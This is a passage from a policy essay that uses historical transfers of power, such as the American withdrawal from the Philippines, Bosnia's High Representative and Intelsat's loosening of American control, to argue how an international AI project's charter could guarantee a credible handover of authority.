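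| United States in the Philippines, 1934 | July 4, 1946 | Kept to the day |
| Allies in the Rhineland, 1919 | Within 15 years | Left in 1930, about five years early |
| League of Nations in the Saar, 1920 | A vote after 15 years | Kept, and voters chose Nazi Germany |
| UN in East Timor, 1999 | January 2001, later extended | Independence in May 2002 |
| Bosnia's High Representative, 2006 | June 2007, later June 2008 | Missed |
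| Bosnia's High Representative, 2008 | Seven conditions | Still in office in December 2026 |

The United States tried both methods in the Philippines. In 1916 Congress promised the islands independence as soon as they had a stable government. President Wilson told Congress in December 1920 that Filipinos had met this condition, but Congress did nothing. His successor, Warren Harding, sent a mission to reassess. Its leader, General Leonard Wood, who had once governed Cuba, concluded in 1921 that the Filipinos were not ready, although the islands had changed little since Wilson's statement.

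The Tydings–McDuffie Act of 1934 set a date for Philippine independence. Filipinos would elect their own government for a ten-year transition, and the islands would become independent on the July 4 after it ended. Japan conquered the islands in 1942, and the fighting to retake them left Manila in ruins. The United States could have used the destruction as a reason to stay, but it granted independence on schedule.

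The date held partly because powerful Americans wanted it to. During the Depression, farmers wanted protection from Philippine sugar and coconut oil, and unions wanted to stop Filipino immigration. Filipinos also had some say, since their legislature had rejected an earlier version of the law that would have let the United States keep army bases. A government is most likely to set a firm date when it is already willing to leave, so the table probably makes dates look more effective than they are.

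The ten-year transition also mattered, because by 1946 an elected government was in place to take over. If an AI project's successors started work well before the deadline, the holder would find it harder to claim that nobody was ready.

The UN ran East Timor for less than three years after the territory voted to leave Indonesia. The UN administrator, Sérgio Vieira de Mello, had nearly all executive and legislative power, but the UN gained little by keeping it, and its members were paying for the mission. The UN may have left too early. In 2006 East Timor's soldiers and police fought one another, about 150,000 people fled their homes, and foreign troops returned.

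### Bosnia's unfinished list

The Dayton agreement, which ended Bosnia's war in 1995, created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. In 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, the group of governments and organizations behind the office, let the High Representative impose laws and dismiss elected officials. The Council's steering board later planned to close the office in June 2007, postponed the closure to June 2008, and then replaced the deadline with conditions.

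In February 2008 the board replaced the date with a list of requirements known as 5+2. Bosnia had to divide state property and military property between its levels of government, carry out an arbitration ruling on the district of Brčko, put public finances in order and entrench the rule of law. It also had to sign an agreement with the European Union, which it did that June, and the board had to judge that Bosnia was complying fully with the peace agreement.

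A list like this is hard to complete even if nobody obstructs it. If Bosnia had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of seven conditions by a certain date, it would have only a 21% chance of meeting all seven. If each condition it met returned a seventh of the High Representative's powers, Bosnia would on average have regained 80% of them by that date.

Leaders of Republika Srpska, the Serb-dominated part of Bosnia and Herzegovina, want the Office of the High Representative (OHR) closed but resist the state property law that would help to close it. Many Bosniak politicians see the office as protection against those leaders, so they have less reason to hurry its closure. In 2003 Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin compared the office to British rule in India and argued that it was holding back Bosnian democracy. Tanja Topić, an analyst quoted in European Western Balkans' *What's the future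 of OHR in Bosnia and Herzegovina after Schmidt leaves?* (2026), says instead that the country's politicians have shown they need a guardian. Both views may be right, in which case the politicians' failures justify closing the office as well as keeping it.

Christian Schmidt, who became High Representative in 2021, had hoped to finish the list and close the office before he left (Karadza 2026, *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH*). But in May 2026 he announced that he would resign. Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026) attributes his resignation to American pressure. The board hoped to appoint a successor by July 14, but the United States backed an Italian diplomat and European governments backed a French one (European Western Balkans 2026, *Louis J. Crishock appointed as the Acting High Representative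 for BiH*). Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, took over as acting High Representative on July 1. The board met in Sarajevo in early December without choosing anyone, and Crishock said that Bosnia still had conditions left to meet (RTV Slon's *Crishock*).

Even some supporters of the Office of the High Representative want it to close eventually. Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026) reports that Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said so in July. *KRAJ OHR "SVIRA" I AMERIKA*, in the Serbian newspaper Novosti, reports that an American diplomat told the UN Security Council in October that success might require the High Representative to work toward abolishing his own job. But most of the council's members still supported the office and its powers.

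That month Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, proposed appointing a last High Representative with one task and a clear deadline (Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026)). Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, supported the idea, according to Slobodna Bosna's *BOSNA ZASLUŽUJE BOLJE OD SADAŠNJEG HAOSA!* (2026). The earlier deadlines failed because the board that set them could also move them. A new deadline would be more credible if the office's powers lapsed on that day unless the board agreed unanimously to keep them.

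Closing the High Representative's office would leave the laws it had imposed in place. When the board appointed Crishock, it told him to protect his predecessors' decisions from any challenge. Milorad Dodik, the former president of Republika Srpska, lost his post in 2025 after being convicted of defying the High Representative, and he wants those decisions annulled. Even if an AI project's orders ended with its authority, it would leave behind licenses and safety rules that companies relied on. Its charter should specify which of them survive and who may repeal them, or companies will spend the project's last year fighting over them.

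### What the former ruler keeps

Cuba became formally independent in May 1902, but only after writing the Platt Amendment, an American law, into its constitution. The amendment let the United States intervene to protect Cuban independence and orderly government. It also restricted Cuba's treaties and debts and required the country to provide land for American naval stations. Edelstein explains that the right to intervene encouraged disorder. After the president's party swept the elections of 1905, the opposition had a reason to revolt, because fighting would bring back American troops, and they might remove the government. American troops did return in 1906, stayed until 1909, and intervened again in 1912 and 1917.

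A similar clause in an AI charter might let the holder retake control after a serious accident. A company that had lost out in the handover would gain by exaggerating or even causing an accident. It would be safer to give emergency powers to a different body that could stop a dangerous system but not restore the monopoly.

The United States gave up its right to intervene in Cuba in 1934 but kept its base at Guantánamo Bay. The lease ends only if both governments agree or the Americans leave, so Cuba cannot end it alone. In the Philippines, the United States took 99-year leases on bases in 1947, but a 1966 agreement made them expire in 1991. That year the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty by 12 votes to 11, and the last American forces left in 1992. Because the leases had an end date, the Philippines could recover the bases by refusing to renew.

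Japan regained its sovereignty in April 1952. A security treaty that took effect the same day let American troops stay indefinitely and help put down large riots if the Japanese government asked. A new treaty in 1960 dropped the riot clause and let either side leave with a year's notice after ten years. From 1970, Japan could threaten to end the treaty that allowed American bases in the country, which was probably one reason the United States returned Okinawa in 1972, though it kept most of its bases there. The Japanese government accepted those terms, but the people of Okinawa, who had to live beside the bases, never got a separate vote on them.

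West Germany recovered its powers in stages. It elected a government in 1949, while the United States, Britain and France still controlled its foreign policy and disarmament. It got a foreign ministry in 1951 and most of its remaining powers in May 1955. (Edelstein dates the end of the occupation to 1952, when the governments signed a treaty that France's parliament later blocked.) The Americans wanted German soldiers after the Korean War began, so Chancellor Konrad Adenauer could bargain for sovereignty.

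The three powers kept emergency rights to protect their troops, but these would lapse once West Germany passed suitable laws, which it did in 1968. This condition was better than most of Bosnia's because West Germany could meet it by a vote of its own parliament. The Allies' remaining rights, over Berlin and a final peace settlement, ended with German reunification.

The handovers of power in Okinawa and West Germany both had secret terms. In 1969 President Nixon and Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Satō, signed a secret minute that would let American nuclear weapons return to Okinawa in an emergency. In 1968 West Germany made confidential agreements that let the United States, Britain and France keep asking its intelligence services to intercept communications for the protection of their troops. Germany canceled those agreements only in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks.

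An AI project might ask to keep a copy of an older model for research, or the right to update the models it had handed over. Update rights would be far more dangerous, because a single update could make the recipients' AI obey the project. The charter should give every such right an expiry date, let the recipients refuse to renew it, and void any right that was not published.

### Successors made to suit the holder

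Evelyn Baring, who ran Egypt for Britain, wrote in 1886 that the country was not civilized enough "to walk by itself". British officials later limited Egyptian higher education to slow the growth of nationalism, which reduced the number of people who could have run the country without them. Holding back successors in this way lets a ruler keep claiming that they aren't ready.

Edelstein also quotes Smedley Butler, an American marine officer, on an election in occupied Haiti. The marines announced the election five minutes before the polls opened and brought in 400 voters who would support their candidate. "Our candidates always win," Butler said. But choosing a friendly successor doesn't guarantee influence. The Americans favored anticommunists in South Korea, but by the end of the occupation in 1948 they had alienated the new president, Syngman Rhee, so badly that he no longer took their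 advice.

A constitution can stay in force after its drafters come to want something different. American officials drafted Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946, including a clause that renounces war. Within a few years, the United States wanted Japan to rearm, and the clause was an obstacle. Japan has never amended the document, possibly because most people like it, or because an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of parliament and a referendum.

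Those who receive authority can also shape the new system to suit themselves. East Timor elected an assembly in August 2001 to write its constitution, and one party, Fretilin, won 55 of the 88 seats. The assembly then made itself the country's first parliament without another election. Similarly, companies that receive an AI project's models can keep newcomers out if they also write the licensing rules.

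So neither the holder nor the first license holders should choose the regulators. The charter could also make the new rules easy to change for the first two or three years, when their flaws would become clear, and harder afterwards.

### Why the United States loosened its hold on Intelsat

In Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which Forethought based its treaty for an international AI project, the dominant partner gave up control without a war. In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead of its allies in satellites. Congress created a private company, Comsat, to run the American part of a worldwide system. Under an interim agreement of August 1964, Comsat got 61% of the votes and managed the consortium. New members could dilute the founders' shares by at most 17%, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6% (0.83 × 61%).

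European governments disliked this arrangement and insisted that it be temporary. The members aimed to have a permanent agreement by the start of 1970, but the interim terms would continue if they missed that date. That default favored the United States. The talks ran late, but the members completed new agreements in 1971, which took effect in February 1973.

The new terms linked each member's share to its use of the system and generally capped its vote on the board at 40%. If all but three board members voted together, they could overrule even the largest member. Comsat remained the manager under contract for six more years, and then an international staff took over. By the early 1980s the American share was about a quarter.

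The partners' strongest leverage was that an international telephone call needs a station at each end. Comsat could put a satellite over the Atlantic, but it couldn't sell calls to France unless the French telephone authority connected them. Rival technology probably gave the partners less leverage. France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build a satellite called Symphonie, and the Soviet Union proposed its own network in 1968. But Symphonie needed an American rocket, and the United States agreed to launch it only with limits on its commercial use.

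The United States also gave up less than the vote shares suggest. Although it lost control of Intelsat, it remained the largest member, and American manufacturers kept winning most of the work. Members that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid doing it significant economic harm.

Forethought calls Intelsat a proof of concept for a multilateral project to build an important technology, and argues that AGI will probably be used mainly for commerce. Intelsat is good evidence that allies can found such a project. It is weaker evidence that the strongest member will later loosen its control, because Intelsat needed other countries to connect its calls, while a superintelligence might not need anyone abroad. The founders could create a similar dependence by routing the project's services in each country through a local operator that the government there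 could order to disconnect, but this would work only while the project still needed foreign customers.

Competition, rather than the charter, ended Intelsat's monopoly. In 1984 President Reagan decided to allow private rivals. In 1988 one of them launched its first satellite, and the first transatlantic fiber-optic cable opened. An American law passed in 2000 helped push Intelsat to privatize by threatening to restrict its access to the American market unless it did so on Congress's terms. The United States had long since lost its majority in Intelsat, but it could still dictate much of what came next because Intelsat needed American customers. In July 2001 Intelsat became a private company, owned at first mostly by the telephone companies and agencies that had been its members. A small intergovernmental body remained to protect service to poorer countries.
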